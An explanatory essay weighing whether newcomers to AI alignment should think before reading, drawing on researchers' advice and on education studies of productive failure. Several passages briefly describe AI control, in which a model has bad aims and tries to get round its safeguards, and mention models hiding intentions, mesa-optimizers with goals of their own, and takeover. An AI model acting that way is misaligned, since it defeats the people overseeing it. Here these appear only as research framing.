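# Should new alignment researchers invent their own frameworks before studying established ones?

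## What does inventing a framework first mean, and how could one tell whether it helps?

Much current research uses "ensuring that AI behaves as intended" as its working definition of AI alignment, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026). Broader definitions also cover a system's goals and values. But scientists still know little about what coherent goals or values, if any, today's systems have, so most of the work is about behaviour.

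New alignment researchers get opposite advice on how to begin. Some experienced researchers tell them to think about the problem themselves before reading others' work, so that existing ideas do not shape their own. Others tell them to read first, so that they do not spend a year repeating old work. Both sides make claims about how people learn and how new ideas arise, and researchers outside AI have tested some of those claims.

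### Frameworks, and a field without an agreed one

A framework here means a way of stating the alignment problem, including its central concepts and what would count as a solution. Frameworks can differ widely. In assistance games, the difficulty is that the machine does not know what its user wants, and the central concepts are the user's goals and the machine's uncertainty about them. A solution would be a machine that works out those goals from the user's behaviour and acts on them while it remains unsure. AI control assumes that the machine already has bad aims and is trying to get round its safeguards. A solution would be a set of arrangements that get useful work out of the machine and prevent sabotage, even if nobody ever corrects its aims.

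Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, a catalogue of dozens of research agendas, has entries for both. A research agenda is a set of connected questions that people pursue within one framework. Someone who joins a control agenda might ask how to catch a model that hides its intentions, while someone who invents a framework has to decide, among other things, whether hidden intentions are the right thing to worry about.

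That decision has practical consequences. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) sorts uses of the word "alignment" by what is being aligned and to what. On one view, alignment means making a model's measurable behaviour match its developer's intentions. On another, it means making the deployed system, in its social setting, meet an outside norm such as fairness. On a third, it means shaping what a future, much more capable system optimises for so that it does not take over. These views can recommend opposite things. Training a model to make fewer false statements looks like progress to someone worried about misinformation, while someone worried about takeover may object that it makes a possibly hostile system more competent.

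Many researchers call alignment pre-paradigmatic. The term comes from the work of the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, who used "paradigm" to mean roughly the concepts, methods and examples of good work that members of a mature science share. Members of a pre-paradigmatic field do not yet agree on its basic concepts, problems and standards of success. *Pre-paradigmatic*, by the agent foundations group Dovetail, applies the term both to alignment and to agent foundations, the attempt to define notions such as agency and optimisation mathematically. Dovetail thinks that researchers do broadly agree on which phenomena need explaining, whereas the textbook of CeSIA, the French Center for AI Safety, lists the core problems themselves among the things in dispute.

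Researchers also disagree about what success would require. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, Jan Leike, who leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, says developers can improve their safeguards step by step along with their models. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first to write about AI takeover, fears there is not enough time.

The label probably fits some parts of the field better than others. Arb Research estimated that more than 500 full-time equivalent staff work on iterative alignment, which means nudging a model towards better outputs during training. That many people could hardly work together without shared methods, whatever they think about the long run.

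Where the label does fit, a newcomer to alignment who reads first learns one of several competing statements of the problem, rather than tools that nearly everyone in the field uses, as a physics student would. The newcomer may well not notice the other statements. Jha and colleagues point to a citation analysis by Roytburg and Miller in which researchers on AI ethics and researchers on AI safety mostly cited their own side. A framework can also hide options, and *What just happened?*, a critical history of the field, contains an example. Paul Christiano argued for work on "prosaic" AI, meaning AI built without any fundamentally new insight into intelligence, and contrasted this with research on understanding intelligence. *What just happened?* objects that the contrast left out a further option, using an understanding of intelligence to align prosaic AI.

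This lack of agreement is a reason to think before reading. But if a field has no common standard of success, nobody can tell newcomers with much authority whether their own frameworks are any good.

### Three pieces of advice that sound alike

"Think for yourself first" can mean at least three things.

- **Do not read at all.** Existing work is mostly confused, or will contaminate your thinking, so leave it alone.
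- **Read after a first attempt of your own.** Spend an afternoon or a few weeks writing down what the problem is and what a solution would look like. Then read, and compare.
- **Read the minimum and then start research.** Learn enough to work on a real question, and go back to the literature when the question demands it.

People easily mix these up. The title of a much-cited forum question, *Under what circumstances is “don’t look at existing research” good advice?*, suggests not reading at all. But one of the two passages it discusses, from a field guide by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, recommends letting one's questions determine how often to go back to papers, which means reading the minimum. In the other, the alignment researcher Alex Turner describes staring at a problem while ignoring existing thinking "as much as possible", which could be a first step or a permanent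 habit.

Reading after an attempt changes the order of the two activities and can leave the total amount of reading the same, while the other two policies change the amount. An experiment that varies only the order therefore cannot show that a newcomer can skip the literature. Similarly, if a newcomer wasted two years by never reading, that is not an argument against spending a week thinking alone first.

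### Trying first and being taught first

Education researchers have studied the order of instruction and problem-solving for decades. In problem-solving first (PS-I), learners attempt a problem before anyone teaches them the concept that solves it. In instruction first (I-PS), a teacher explains the concept and learners then practise on problems. Productive failure is a form of problem-solving first in which teachers expect learners to fail initially and build the later lesson on their attempts.

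Kapur and Roll (2023), in *Productive Failure*, illustrate the method with a football club that has to choose between three strikers. Pupils see how many goals each man scored in each of 20 years, and have to invent a formula that shows who is the most consistent. The numbers block the easy answers, because all three strikers average 14 goals a year and all three range from 9 to 19. What statisticians would use is the standard deviation:

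SD = √( Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² / N )

Here xᵢ is the number of goals in one year, x̄ is the striker's average and N is the number of years. One takes each year's distance from the average, squares it, averages the squares and takes the square root. This gives about 2.4, 2.6 and 3.4 for the three strikers, and the club should hire the striker whose figure is 2.4.

Pupils in the problem-solving-first class spend forty minutes on this without knowing what a standard deviation is. In the consolidation phase that follows, the teacher compares their formulas with one another and then works through the accepted one. In the instruction-first class, the teacher begins with worked examples of the accepted formula, and pupils get the problem about the strikers later, as an exercise. Both classes are eventually taught the formula. Kapur and Roll stress this, describing their method as delaying information rather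 than withholding it, so their research doesn't support advice not to read at all.

Suppose the pupils get the table of goals without a question, and have to think up questions they could answer with it. This is problem posing, which Cai and Rott (2023), in *On understanding mathematical problem-posing processes*, define as generating new problems from a given situation or reformulating existing ones. Inventing an alignment framework is more like problem posing than like the striker exercise, where the club's managers have already decided that consistency is what counts and the teacher already knows the right formula. A newcomer to alignment has to decide what counts, and at the consolidation stage there are several rival answers to compare with but no accepted one. Results from classrooms may still carry over to alignment, but that has to be argued for.

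### Understanding an idea and having a new one

After the lessons the pupils take a test, and the type of question matters. Procedural knowledge is being able to carry out a method, so pupils calculate the standard deviation of some numbers. Conceptual knowledge is understanding why the method works. Pupils might have to say what is missing from a faulty formula for consistency, or explain why the real formula divides by N. Without the division, a striker would look less consistent merely because he had played more seasons. Transfer is using what one has learned on a problem unlike those one practised. Kapur and Roll's example is normalisation, which puts scores from different scales on a common footing. The pupils had no lesson on it, but someone who understands standard deviation can work it out.

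All these questions have answers that the examiner knows in advance. A test of originality cannot work that way, because it is meant to find ideas the examiner did not have. Novelty also depends on which earlier ideas are used for comparison. An idea can be new to the person who has it, rare among the people in one experiment, or new to the field, and only the last kind moves a field forward. A pupil who reinvented the standard deviation would have done something impressive but added nothing to statistics. Similarly, a newcomer to alignment who independently arrives at assistance games may be well prepared to understand the literature but has nothing new to publish.

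Psychologists who study originality usually set open-ended tasks. They count how rare each idea is among the participants, or ask judges to rate the ideas without knowing which condition each participant was in. They often rate usefulness separately, because nonsensical ideas can also be rare. Much of this research concerns fixation, the tendency to reproduce features of examples or familiar methods when trying to produce something new. Fixation is the main reason to suspect that the same teaching could improve understanding but reduce originality. A worked example that helps a student understand a method may also make it harder for the student to think of a different one.

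Making many attempts doesn't guarantee good attempts or better learning. In *The effect of contrasting cases during problem solving*, Loibl, Tillema and colleagues (2020) scored pupils' attempts separately from what they learned. Pupils who tried problems before instruction made more attempts, but of lower quality, and delaying instruction did not by itself improve their conceptual understanding.

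The dispute needs two kinds of experiment, one on understanding and one on originality. The first would randomly assign newcomers to think first or read first, give both groups the same materials and total hours, and set them the same test. The second would assign newcomers the same way but ask each for a research proposal, and experts would compare the anonymized proposals with the existing literature. The experts would judge the proposals through their own frameworks, which is a real difficulty in a pre-paradigmatic field. Their ratings at the end of a course could also measure only promise, because it may take years to find out whether a framework is useful.

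Random assignment is meant to avoid the bias in personal testimony. Successful researchers who began by thinking alone can recommend it from experience, but those who began the same way, got nowhere and left the field seldom write guides for beginners. People who choose to start alone may also already be more confident or better prepared than those who don't.

### How to read an effect size

Studies of teaching use different tests with different scales, so researchers convert their results into effect sizes. The one that matters most here is Hedges' g, the difference between two group averages in standard deviations, with a correction for small samples:

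g = J × (M₁ − M₂) / s

M₁ and M₂ are the group averages, s is the standard deviation of scores within the groups, and J is the correction, which is slightly below 1. With 30 pupils in each group, J is about 0.99, so one can ignore it.

If an instruction-first class averages 60 points on an exam, and the standard deviation is 15 in both classes, a g of 0.36 in favour of problem-solving first means that the problem-solving-first class averages about 65.4. If scores follow a bell curve, the average pupil in that class scores above about 64% of the instruction-first class, compared with 50% if there were no effect. The two classes still overlap heavily. A random pupil from the problem-solving-first class scores higher than a random pupil from the instruction-first class only about 60% of the time.

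The value in this example comes from Kapur and Roll, who report it as the average advantage of problem-solving first in conceptual understanding and transfer across 166 comparisons. Their 95% confidence interval runs from 0.20 to 0.51, so the 64% could be anywhere from about 58% to 69%. Such an average can include studies that found the opposite effect. g also depends on how much pupils' scores vary, since a five-point gain produces a larger g in a class where everyone scores about the same. An originality rating can have an effect size too, but there is no fixed amount of conceptual understanding that a field should give up for one more new idea.

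## What have alignment researchers advised newcomers, and for what reasons?

Alignment researchers have mostly argued about this from their own experience, and much of the argument dates from 2019. That year the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published its field guide, and Alex Turner, then a PhD student, described how he worked. Kaj Sotala, who writes on the forum LessWrong, noticed that both MIRI and Turner told people to do their own thinking and not to rely much on existing work. This puzzled him because nobody recommends that students invent their own mathematics, and people who try to invent physics without studying it tend to become cranks. He asked when the advice is good, and the answers cover most of the positions people take today.

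Some of the disagreement is about values, such as how much understanding to give up to get a result sooner. But most of it is about facts: whether existing work anchors a newcomer's thinking, whether that work is any good, whether shared reading gives everyone the same ideas, and how much time thinking alone wastes.

### Hardly anyone recommends reading everything first

MIRI's *Alignment Research Field Guide* was written mainly for MIRIx groups, which were outside groups that wanted to work on open problems. People asked how such a group could do meaningful research in a single afternoon. MIRI replied that the question came from a mistaken view of research, in which people first study what is known and then contribute something new. There is always more to study, and it is hard to tell in advance how much is needed, so people with this view can hesitate forever. They may also start collecting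 information for its own sake.

MIRI suggests that a group begin by listing what its members don't know how to do or feel confused about. They then pick the question that interests them most and write down everything they think they know about it, whether or not it is true. Next, they make each claim precise enough to be definitely true or false. If nobody has a question, they should assume they know how to solve the whole problem and fill in the details until they get stuck. MIRI expects the first few ideas to be wrong but wants people to try to make them work anyway, to find out what goes wrong. It doesn't object to reading papers along the way.

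Rohin Shah, then a PhD student at Berkeley and the main critic of thinking first in the 2019 debate, agreed with part of this. He often heard people say they would be ready for AI safety once they had learned linear algebra, probability theory, computational complexity, machine learning and deep reinforcement learning. Shah thought they could and should think about important questions long before then. In *7 traps that (we think) new alignment researchers often fall into*, Akash Wasil and Thomas Larsen (2022) likewise warned against reading everything before contributing anything. They thought a newcomer could get near the frontier of alignment knowledge in six months to a year, which makes a long apprenticeship look unnecessary. But they added that people can overcorrect, for example by never learning the relevant mathematics.

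This advice helps only people who would otherwise read too much, and it is unclear how common they are. In a later argument on LessWrong, one participant said that people err in both directions and that the two sides probably have different examples in mind. Another replied that they could not think of any case of too much reading, and nobody in the exchange gave figures.

### Anchoring

One of Turner's reasons for ignoring existing ideas at first was that this had helped him avoid anchoring, which means starting from someone else's idea and never getting far from it. Spelled out, the argument is roughly this:

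1. People who meet an existing idea first tend to stay close to it.
2. The existing ideas in alignment are not close to a good solution.
3. A newcomer who starts without them has a reasonable chance of getting somewhere better.
4. So newcomers should think before they read.

All three premises are empirical. Psychologists can test whether people stay close to ideas they have just met without involving alignment researchers. The other two premises, about how good the existing ideas are and how well a newcomer would do without them, are much harder to test. Even if the field's ideas are poor, a newcomer's could be worse.

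Turner believed in retrospect that he had avoided anchoring, but his experience is weak evidence because he couldn't know what he would have thought if he had read first. People can also anchor on a convenient example. Turner worked on how to stop an AI from having large side effects, and at first he thought about a machine that might break vases. He wrote that this example had helped him grasp the problem even though it was misleading.

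He limited his advice to young fields and fields that still lack the right formalism. He did not expect it to work in physics or abstract algebra. He also made an exception for basic tools, since it would be silly to work on logical uncertainty (roughly, how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements one hasn't proved) without knowing propositional logic. A notice now above his text says that, as of 2024, the text no longer describes how he does research. He doesn't necessarily endorse his old examples as good practice, nor does he necessarily renounce them. This is a reason not to count him as a current advocate, but he doesn't indicate that the method failed.

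Sotala doubted that a field's age was the right criterion, because philosophy is old and people still sometimes do well there by starting afresh. One person who replied suggested considering how long the newcomer intends to stay. On this view, someone who needs a result from a field and will then leave should just read, while someone who will spend years on its problems has more to gain from a fresh look and has time for the delay.

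### Is the existing work any good?

Turner's other reason was that he expected existing work to be confused and unhelpful. When he wondered whether "responsibility for outcomes" has a simple core, he decided almost at once that it doesn't, without looking at what philosophers had written about it.

The most thorough recent version of this view is Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment*, from around the end of 2025. Benson-Tilsen suggests reading Eliezer Yudkowsky's less mathematical writings on alignment, and then "not reading very much more". He thinks the field hasn't solved its problems, stated them well, or identified the important ones, so a newcomer can't look up what the problems are, and could read everything written on alignment without gaining the understanding needed to solve it.

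Even if all this is true, it shows only that reading isn't enough. Benson-Tilsen himself doesn't quite believe that reading is useless. He complains that researchers fail to build on what others have learned, and tells newcomers to study those lessons while deferring as little as possible. He also wants them to practise breaking proposals, which means finding the fundamental reason why each one cannot work. He tells them to break five, then come up with one or two of their own and break those, then break more from the literature, which would be hard to do without reading it.

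He seems to worry less about reading itself than about what people absorb from it without noticing, especially assumptions about which questions matter. In an earlier exchange on LessWrong, he called this harmless in most fields but catastrophic in alignment, "because our frames are bad". He said that when he is thinking at his best, he reads a paragraph and then thinks for an hour. He prefers philosophy, theoretical biology or linguistics to machine-learning papers.

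The short reading list doesn't fit this worry well, since a newcomer who reads Yudkowsky and little else encounters only one framework. Benson-Tilsen acknowledges, though, that he offers his advice without evidence and only to people who want to attack the hardest technical problems. He had tried to solve those problems for about a decade and had mentored others with "unknown success".

A critic in that earlier exchange used the natural abstraction hypothesis as a test case. The hypothesis is, roughly, that different minds will tend to form the same high-level concepts. Alignment researchers on LessWrong had worked on it more or less from scratch, but the critic argued that most of the relevant research came from outside their circle, so a newcomer interested in it would do better to begin with that research. Benson-Tilsen conceded that the critic might well be right about the hypothesis's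 consequences for machine learning, but doubted that the same was true of its more philosophical side.

Olli Järviniemi, in *Part 2 - rant on LW culture about how to do research*, describes how advice of this kind affected him. He had picked up the idea that one ought to work out from scratch how to align a superintelligence. He couldn't, so he did nothing, or something only loosely related. When he started an alignment programme, he saw that working researchers rely heavily on earlier work and make small improvements. He says he is reporting the advice's effect on him, which may not be what anyone meant by it. This is only one case, but beginners seldom hear accounts like it.

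Benson-Tilsen thinks most people in the field don't do real alignment research, so he could reply that the researchers Järviniemi watched weren't working on the real problem. More such observations wouldn't resolve their disagreement, because each judges existing work by his own framework.

### A hundred people with the same ideas

MIRI also called for "explorers, not exploiters" in the field as a whole, because it did not want a hundred bright minds asking the same questions from the same assumptions.

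A small calculation shows what this argument needs. Suppose that each newcomer who thinks alone has a 1% chance of finding a useful new framework, and that their attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of a hundred succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.01)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

Now suppose all hundred read the same texts first and come up with only five different ideas. If each idea still has a 1% chance of working, the chance that at least one works falls to about 5%. To get back to 63%, reading would have to raise each idea's chance to about 18%.

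The numbers are invented, but the argument depends on how much more alike people's ideas become when they have read the same things, and how much better those ideas get. Both could be measured. The argument also assumes that people who haven't read anything think independently, but John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, claims that newcomers mostly arrive with the same ideas anyway.

Advice that is good for the field can also be bad for the person who takes it. In the calculation, about ninety-nine of the hundred explorers find nothing. MIRI could accept that more easily than someone who has savings for one year and needs a job when the year ends.

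If the problem is that newcomers all read the same things, they could also read more widely. *If I Were Emperor of New AI Safety Researcher Training*, a blog post from April 2026, adds works from outside the AI safety community to the usual reading. They include Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents*, on why complex systems fail, James C. Scott's *Seeing Like a State*, on the damage done by simplified measures, and two pieces of fiction about machine minds that Stanisław Lem wrote in 1973. The post also suggests spending about 20 hours using a leading AI model for real tasks and keeping a log of surprises. Someone who followed this programme would read much more than Benson-Tilsen recommends and might still develop unusual ideas, though this would be less likely if every course adopted the same outside books.

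One safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI began working on AI safety before reading *Superintelligence*, the Nick Bostrom book that introduced many people to the subject. A background in numerical algorithms had given them different tools and a better feel for how methods behave when every step contains some error. But they also said they had learned a great deal from colleagues from the start and had never spent long developing views alone. Their originality seems to have come from knowing another field well.

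### What thinking alone costs

Shah "almost always" disagreed with the advice to ignore existing research, including in alignment. He thought people should look for existing research as soon as they have a question, and that they should have one almost immediately.

Shah granted that people learn more by working from first principles. They try many approaches that fail, which gives them a feeling for why the answer is what it is. Reading gives them much less of that feeling, and once they know the answer they can't go back and discover it for themselves. Shah even said that someone who wanted only to understand a subject as well as possible should never read existing research on it. But most people want to understand a subject for some other purpose, and would gladly give up some understanding to achieve that purpose much sooner. He thought working from first principles takes so long that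 it is "almost never worthwhile".

The premises that first-principles work produces more understanding and takes far longer are empirical. How much understanding a person should give up to save time is a value judgement. The time lost is small if the first attempt lasts only an afternoon.

Shah was weighing understanding against time, and his answer doesn't discuss Turner's concern about anchoring, which was about having new ideas. He comes closest when he admits that readers may accept a flawed technique they would have seen through if they had derived it themselves. He recommends getting good at finding and questioning the assumptions in an argument. That should help people reject a bad idea, but it's less obvious that it helps them think of a different one.

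Around 2021 Toby Shevlane, who was finishing a PhD on AI governance, advised early-career researchers to extend a line of inquiry that others had begun. He told them that 80 to 100% of their project ideas would be bad. They would be tempted to look for something everyone had missed, but most likely knew too little to succeed.

Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher, objected that this suits fields whose senior members have already divided the problem into sensible parts. He thought the best early-career work in AI safety had come from curiosity and first principles, and gave as examples Wentworth's posts and a paper on mesa-optimizers, trained models that search for ways to reach goals of their own. Shah replied that the paper's junior authors had talked a lot with researchers at MIRI and elsewhere while writing it. He also guessed that more than 95% of incoming AI PhD students at Berkeley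 had bad ideas, and that most would say so a few years later.

Kulveit answered this well. Even if nearly all students come to think their later ideas are better, it doesn't follow that they should have spent less time on the early ones. One would have to ask them that directly, and neither he nor Shah had a survey to cite. Working through their own bad ideas may be part of how they came to have better ones.

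Newcomers also have trouble finding out whether an idea is bad. In *AGI safety career advice* (2023), Richard Ngo tells people who want to start without a mentor to choose research with fast feedback. He sees many junior researchers who want to do "conceptual research", and tells them to assume it is useless until it leads to code or theorems, which they will have to produce themselves. His main exception is threat modelling (working out how AI could cause a catastrophe), though he finds most of that work too vague to be useful.

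Good frameworks can also go unused, and Shah's more recent advice is about that problem. In June 2026 Robert Wiblin, who interviews researchers for a podcast, summarised Shah's talk "How to theorize so empiricists will listen", for people who want others to adopt their safety research.

All of this assumes that some existing agenda is worth joining. One researcher who recommends working quickly on existing agendas has said that this is the wrong approach for anyone who finds them unpromising or overcrowded. How much newcomers lose by thinking alone therefore depends partly on the quality of existing work, which is what the two sides disagreed about most to begin with.

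### How long should the first attempt last?

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of agents and learning, gave Sotala a rule she thinks is almost always correct: first think about the problem yourself, then read everything others have done on it, and then combine what you have learned. She also recommends asking afterwards what the other researchers understood that you didn't, how they came to understand it, and how you could do the same next time.

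Kosoy says that how long to think before reading depends on how fast you can realistically expect to make progress and how far others have probably got. If many talented people have worked on a problem for years, she advises thinking about it just long enough to see why it is hard, unless you know something that most of them didn't. If few people have tried, or only briefly, she thinks a longer attempt makes sense. In either case, she recommends starting to read once you are stuck and don't expect to get unstuck soon, though she warns against giving up too easily.

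By this test, the right answer depends on the area of alignment. Many people already work on iterative alignment, so a newcomer there should probably turn to the literature fairly quickly. Someone with an unusual question in agent foundations could reasonably wait longer.

Kosoy also says that thinking first doesn't help if you don't yet understand the question or why anyone would ask it, or if the answer depends on data you don't have. Occasionally the first attempt solves the problem so clearly, with a proof or a working program, that you hardly need to read at all. She advises being suspicious of such a solution if experts consider the problem difficult.

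One of her reasons is that attempting a problem first makes later reading easier, even if others solved it long ago. She credits Wentworth with this observation, and he gave Sotala an example. As a first-year student, he spent a month-long winter break looking for a fast algorithm for 3-SAT. The problem gives a long list of conditions, each with three parts, and asks whether some assignment of true and false makes at least one part of every condition hold. It is NP-complete, so a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Wentworth knew this, and he found no algorithm. But when he later studied the theory properly, he kept recognising things he had played with, and he says the month was probably his most valuable, per hour, for understanding the subject.

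That is close to productive failure, with a textbook in place of the teacher. Wentworth gained understanding because he went on to read the textbook.

Kulveit, who basically agreed with Kosoy, thought that people around LessWrong often went wrong at this point. Some never get to the reading or give up when it turns out to be hard, and others don't properly combine what they read with their own ideas. He said this produces a strange and insular culture whose members partly credit themselves with discoveries that outsiders already know about, which puts off experts from other fields. He had once been proud of rederiving physics instead of remembering it, but joked that this had stopped being a good approach in about 1940.

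Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind, comes at the question from the other end. His 2025 guide is for newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain what AI models do by looking at their internal workings. He has them learn some basics first, but limits how long they may take:

- **Learning the basics, for at most a month.** Learners build a small language model from scratch and practise the main techniques. They read some papers, but mix the reading with coding.
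- **Mini-projects of one to five days each, for two to four weeks.** The aim is to learn how to explore and run experiments, and the results hardly matter. Learners who have found out nothing in two hours should try another approach. After each project they spend at least an hour going over what went wrong.
- **Longer projects, in sprints of one or two weeks.** Only now do learners put much effort into choosing good problems and writing up results.

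Nanda reasons that people learn fastest where they get feedback fastest, and that working on a project shows them which papers they need. He tells beginners not to worry at first about whether they can pick good problems. They can take one from a mentor or extend an existing paper. He warns that novices often become convinced of a research direction well before they learn to doubt the bad ones. He also calls mechanistic interpretability unusually easy to learn alone, because it has good tutorials and quick experiments. Someone inventing a new framework has neither, and would have to start by choosing a problem, which Nanda's plan postpones.

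*If you don't feel deeply confused about AGI risk*, a post from late 2025 or the first half of 2026, describes what can happen when people don't think the problem through at all. It draws on conversations with roughly 75 fellows at five research programmes, most of them in AI governance. In its author's judgement, many of them could not explain step by step why AI might be catastrophic without appealing to authority. The post attributes this to the programmes' short length (8 to 12 weeks), mentors who bring their own agendas, the need to have a paper to show employers, and embarrassment about admitting confusion.

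Its main suggestion is that fellows write out their own case for why AI is an existential risk without looking anything up. The places where they get stuck reveal assumptions they had taken on trust and can then investigate. Unlike Kosoy's newcomer, who writes before reading, these fellows have usually absorbed the field's main ideas already. So the exercise can show them what they don't understand, but it can't protect them from anchoring on those ideas.

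*If you don't feel deeply confused about AGI risk* also grants that many researchers get their best intuitions from doing research, and says a fellowship that pushes people to produce something is better than one that ends with thirty confused people and no papers. The post therefore asks programmes only to make room for the exercise. It says that by the end, each fellow should be able to explain to a smart outsider one way AI could lead to catastrophe.

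## Do people understand a concept better after trying to invent it?

Wentworth could only guess how much his month with 3-SAT had helped him, because he never took the same course without it. Education researchers can compare the two orders by teaching one class the concept after the pupils try to invent it, and another class before. On average, the pupils who try first understand the concept somewhat better and are equally good at the calculations. It is less clear how much of this difference comes from the order itself.

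### Two lessons without a formula

*Classroom-based Experiments in Productive Failure* (Kapur and Bielaczyc, 2011) describes a comparison with 74 boys aged 14 and 15 at a school in Singapore. The boys in the problem-solving-first class began with a short test, which showed that they didn't know what a standard deviation is. Then they worked in groups of three on the problem of the three football strikers for two 55-minute lessons, without any hints.

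A smaller, made-up table is enough to show why this is hard.

| | Goals in five seasons | Average | Range | Total year-on-year change | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Striker A | 14, 10, 14, 18, 14 | 14 | 8 | 16 | 2.5 |
| Striker B | 10, 10, 14, 18, 18 | 14 | 8 | 8 | 3.6 |

Each striker's season total either equals his average or differs from it by four goals. A's total differs in two seasons and B's in four, so A is steadier.

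Some pupils try the range, the best season minus the worst. It is 8 for both men, so it can't distinguish them, and it uses only two of the five seasons.

Pupils also add up the changes from each year to the next. This leads them to choose the wrong man, because A's changes add up to 16 and B's to 8. The total depends on the order of the seasons. If A had had the same seasons in the order 10, 14, 14, 14, 18, his total would also have been 8. The standard deviation measures every season from the average, so the order makes no difference.

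The real exercise contains the same trap. In Kapur and Roll's table, one striker's goals alternately rise and fall for 20 years. His year-on-year changes add up to 84, nearly as much as the least consistent player's 91 and far more than the most consistent player's 54. Yet his standard deviation is 2.6, close to the most consistent player's 2.4 and well below the least consistent player's 3.4. Sorting each player's seasons from fewest goals to most would reduce all three totals to 10.

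The groups in Singapore came up with about seven ideas each, but no group found the standard deviation. Some drew graphs. Others counted how often a striker hit his average exactly, which ignores how far off he was the rest of the time.

The next two lessons were for consolidation. Kapur and Bielaczyc list ten points that comparing the groups' ideas can bring out, including why to measure from a fixed point, use every season and make the distances positive. A boy who had proposed year-on-year changes would already have a reason to care about the fixed point.

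The other class had the same teacher and the same number of lessons, but learned the formula at the start. The boys then practised in threes and did homework, which the first class didn't get. All of them could solve the striker problem with the formula.

In the final test, both classes averaged 8.7 out of 10 for calculating a standard deviation. On problems about comparing sets of data, the class that had tried first averaged 7.4 and the other class 6.0. The biggest gap was in what Kapur and Bielaczyc call conceptual insight, where the averages were 6.1 and 3.0. That is a g of about 1.4, a very large effect for four lessons.

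Some of this gap probably comes from the choice of questions. The two questions on conceptual insight asked pupils to judge faulty measures of consistency, one of which depended on the order of the data. The first class had spent two lessons producing faulty measures and then heard the teacher compare them, while the second had worked only with the right one. Knowing what is wrong with a bad measure is part of understanding a good one, and it resembles the skill Benson-Tilsen wants newcomers to alignment to practise when he tells them to break proposals. But a test that gives this skill so much weight will favour the class that has practised it.

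Each method also had only one class. If one class was livelier or got on better with the teacher, the effect on the results would look the same as an effect of the teaching order.

The comparison bears on Shah's objection that working from first principles takes too long. Both classes spent four lessons on the topic. The first class gave up practice but calculated just as well as the second. However, two lessons spent struggling with football scores is a much smaller commitment than a year spent on a new alignment framework.

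The exercise was much less successful as a way of finding new ideas. In a larger study of 133 pupils, Kapur (2012) gave groups the striker problem, and those that tried it before being taught produced about six solutions each. Kapur and Roll report that none of these groups found a formula that measured consistency properly. The pupils' understanding improved because a teacher who knew the answer explained it afterwards.

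### Do weaker pupils benefit too?

Pupils who are weaker at mathematics can also benefit from trying to invent a method before being taught it. *Learning from productive failure* (Kapur, 2015) describes a test in three Singapore schools, with 75 high-ability, 114 medium-ability and 113 low-ability pupils. At each level, the pupils who tried first learned more than those taught first. The three groups differed much less in how many solutions they could produce than in their exam results, which suggests that weaker pupils also know enough to attempt a solution.

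*Prior math achievement and inventive production predict learning from productive failure* (Kapur, Saba and Roll, 2023) reports something similar from two further studies. The variety of a pupil's solutions was more strongly associated with later learning than the pupil's earlier achievement in mathematics was. This doesn't show that producing more solutions causes more learning, because a pupil who is interested in the problem may well both produce more solutions and listen more carefully to the teacher.

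Even the weakest of these pupils knew what an average was, could draw a graph, and had a feeling for what "consistent" means. A newcomer to alignment who has never trained a model or read a proof may have less to work with when trying to define "safe" for a machine.

### Randomised studies

In most of these school studies, researchers assigned whole classes to one method or the other. *Productive Failure in Learning Math* (Kapur, 2014) reports two studies that assigned pupils at random. The ninth-graders worked alone rather than in groups, and the topic was again the standard deviation. Pupils who tried first and pupils who were taught first both reached high levels of procedural knowledge, but those who tried first did significantly better on conceptual understanding and on transfer to new problems.

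In the second study, another group studied other pupils' failed attempts before the lesson instead of making their own. They learned more than the pupils who had the lesson first but less than those who had tried to solve the problem themselves. So some of the benefit may come from seeing wrong answers, whoever produced them.

These studies used random assignment, so they are better evidence than the comparison of two classes in Singapore. However, they come from the method's inventor and use his favourite topic.

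Daniel Schwartz and Taylor Martin published two studies in 2004, one of which tests something close to what Kosoy recommends. They taught statistics to ninth-graders. Some pupils invented their own measures during the lessons, while others saw the right procedure and practised it. Later, everyone took a test with a hard problem that needed a method they hadn't learned. For half the pupils in each group, the test also included a worked example they could learn the method from.

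Among pupils given the worked example, those who had spent their lessons inventing did better on the hard problem. Without it, the two groups did equally well. Inventing had made pupils better at learning the method from a written example, though it hadn't given them the method itself. This is probably the most relevant result in this literature for someone deciding whether to think before reading, since a researcher who has tried a problem usually turns to papers next and has no teacher to explain the answer.

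### What 53 studies show together

The average effect of 0.36 that Kapur and Roll report comes from a 2021 meta-analysis by Tanmay Sinha and Kapur, which combined 53 studies with more than 12,000 participants. Most studies supplied several of the 166 comparisons, for instance one for conceptual knowledge and another for transfer. Their statistical model allows for this, so comparisons from the same article aren't treated as independent experiments.

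The 0.36 combines averages of 0.33 for conceptual knowledge, 0.40 for transfer and 0.31 for tests that mixed the two. These differences are small enough to be due to chance. Fifty-one of the comparisons measured procedural knowledge, and their average was −0.03 (95% confidence interval −0.20 to 0.15), so trying first seems to make little difference to whether people can carry out a method.

These studies test a fairly modest kind of transfer. The normalisation question in the striker experiments is new to the pupils, but it is closely related to the earlier problem and has a known answer. A good transfer score doesn't show whether someone could find a better way to state an unsolved problem.

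Sinha and Kapur estimate that about 42% of the variation in results across comparisons reflects real differences in the effect rather than chance. Nearly all of that real variation is between comparisons in the same article. This is some evidence against the suspicion that a few enthusiastic teams produced the whole effect, although studies in Asia, where Kapur did much of his work, found larger effects than studies elsewhere.

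Sinha and Kapur then split the comparisons into groups to see where the method works. For several groups, the interval they print doesn't contain the group's average, so it is hard to know how precise those averages are.

**Age.** The averages rose with age. For children in second to fifth grade, roughly ages 7 to 11, the average was −0.09, very slightly in favour of instruction first. Sinha and Kapur suggest that young children have too little relevant knowledge, or are not yet good at checking their own attempts. The children often produced several solutions, so a shortage of ideas can't be the whole explanation. The lessons may also have been a poor test of the method. Mazziotti, Rummel and colleagues (2019) point out in *Probing boundary conditions of Productive Failure* that earlier studies of young children had mixed results but left out two core parts of the method, group work and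 a comparison of the children's solutions with the accepted one.

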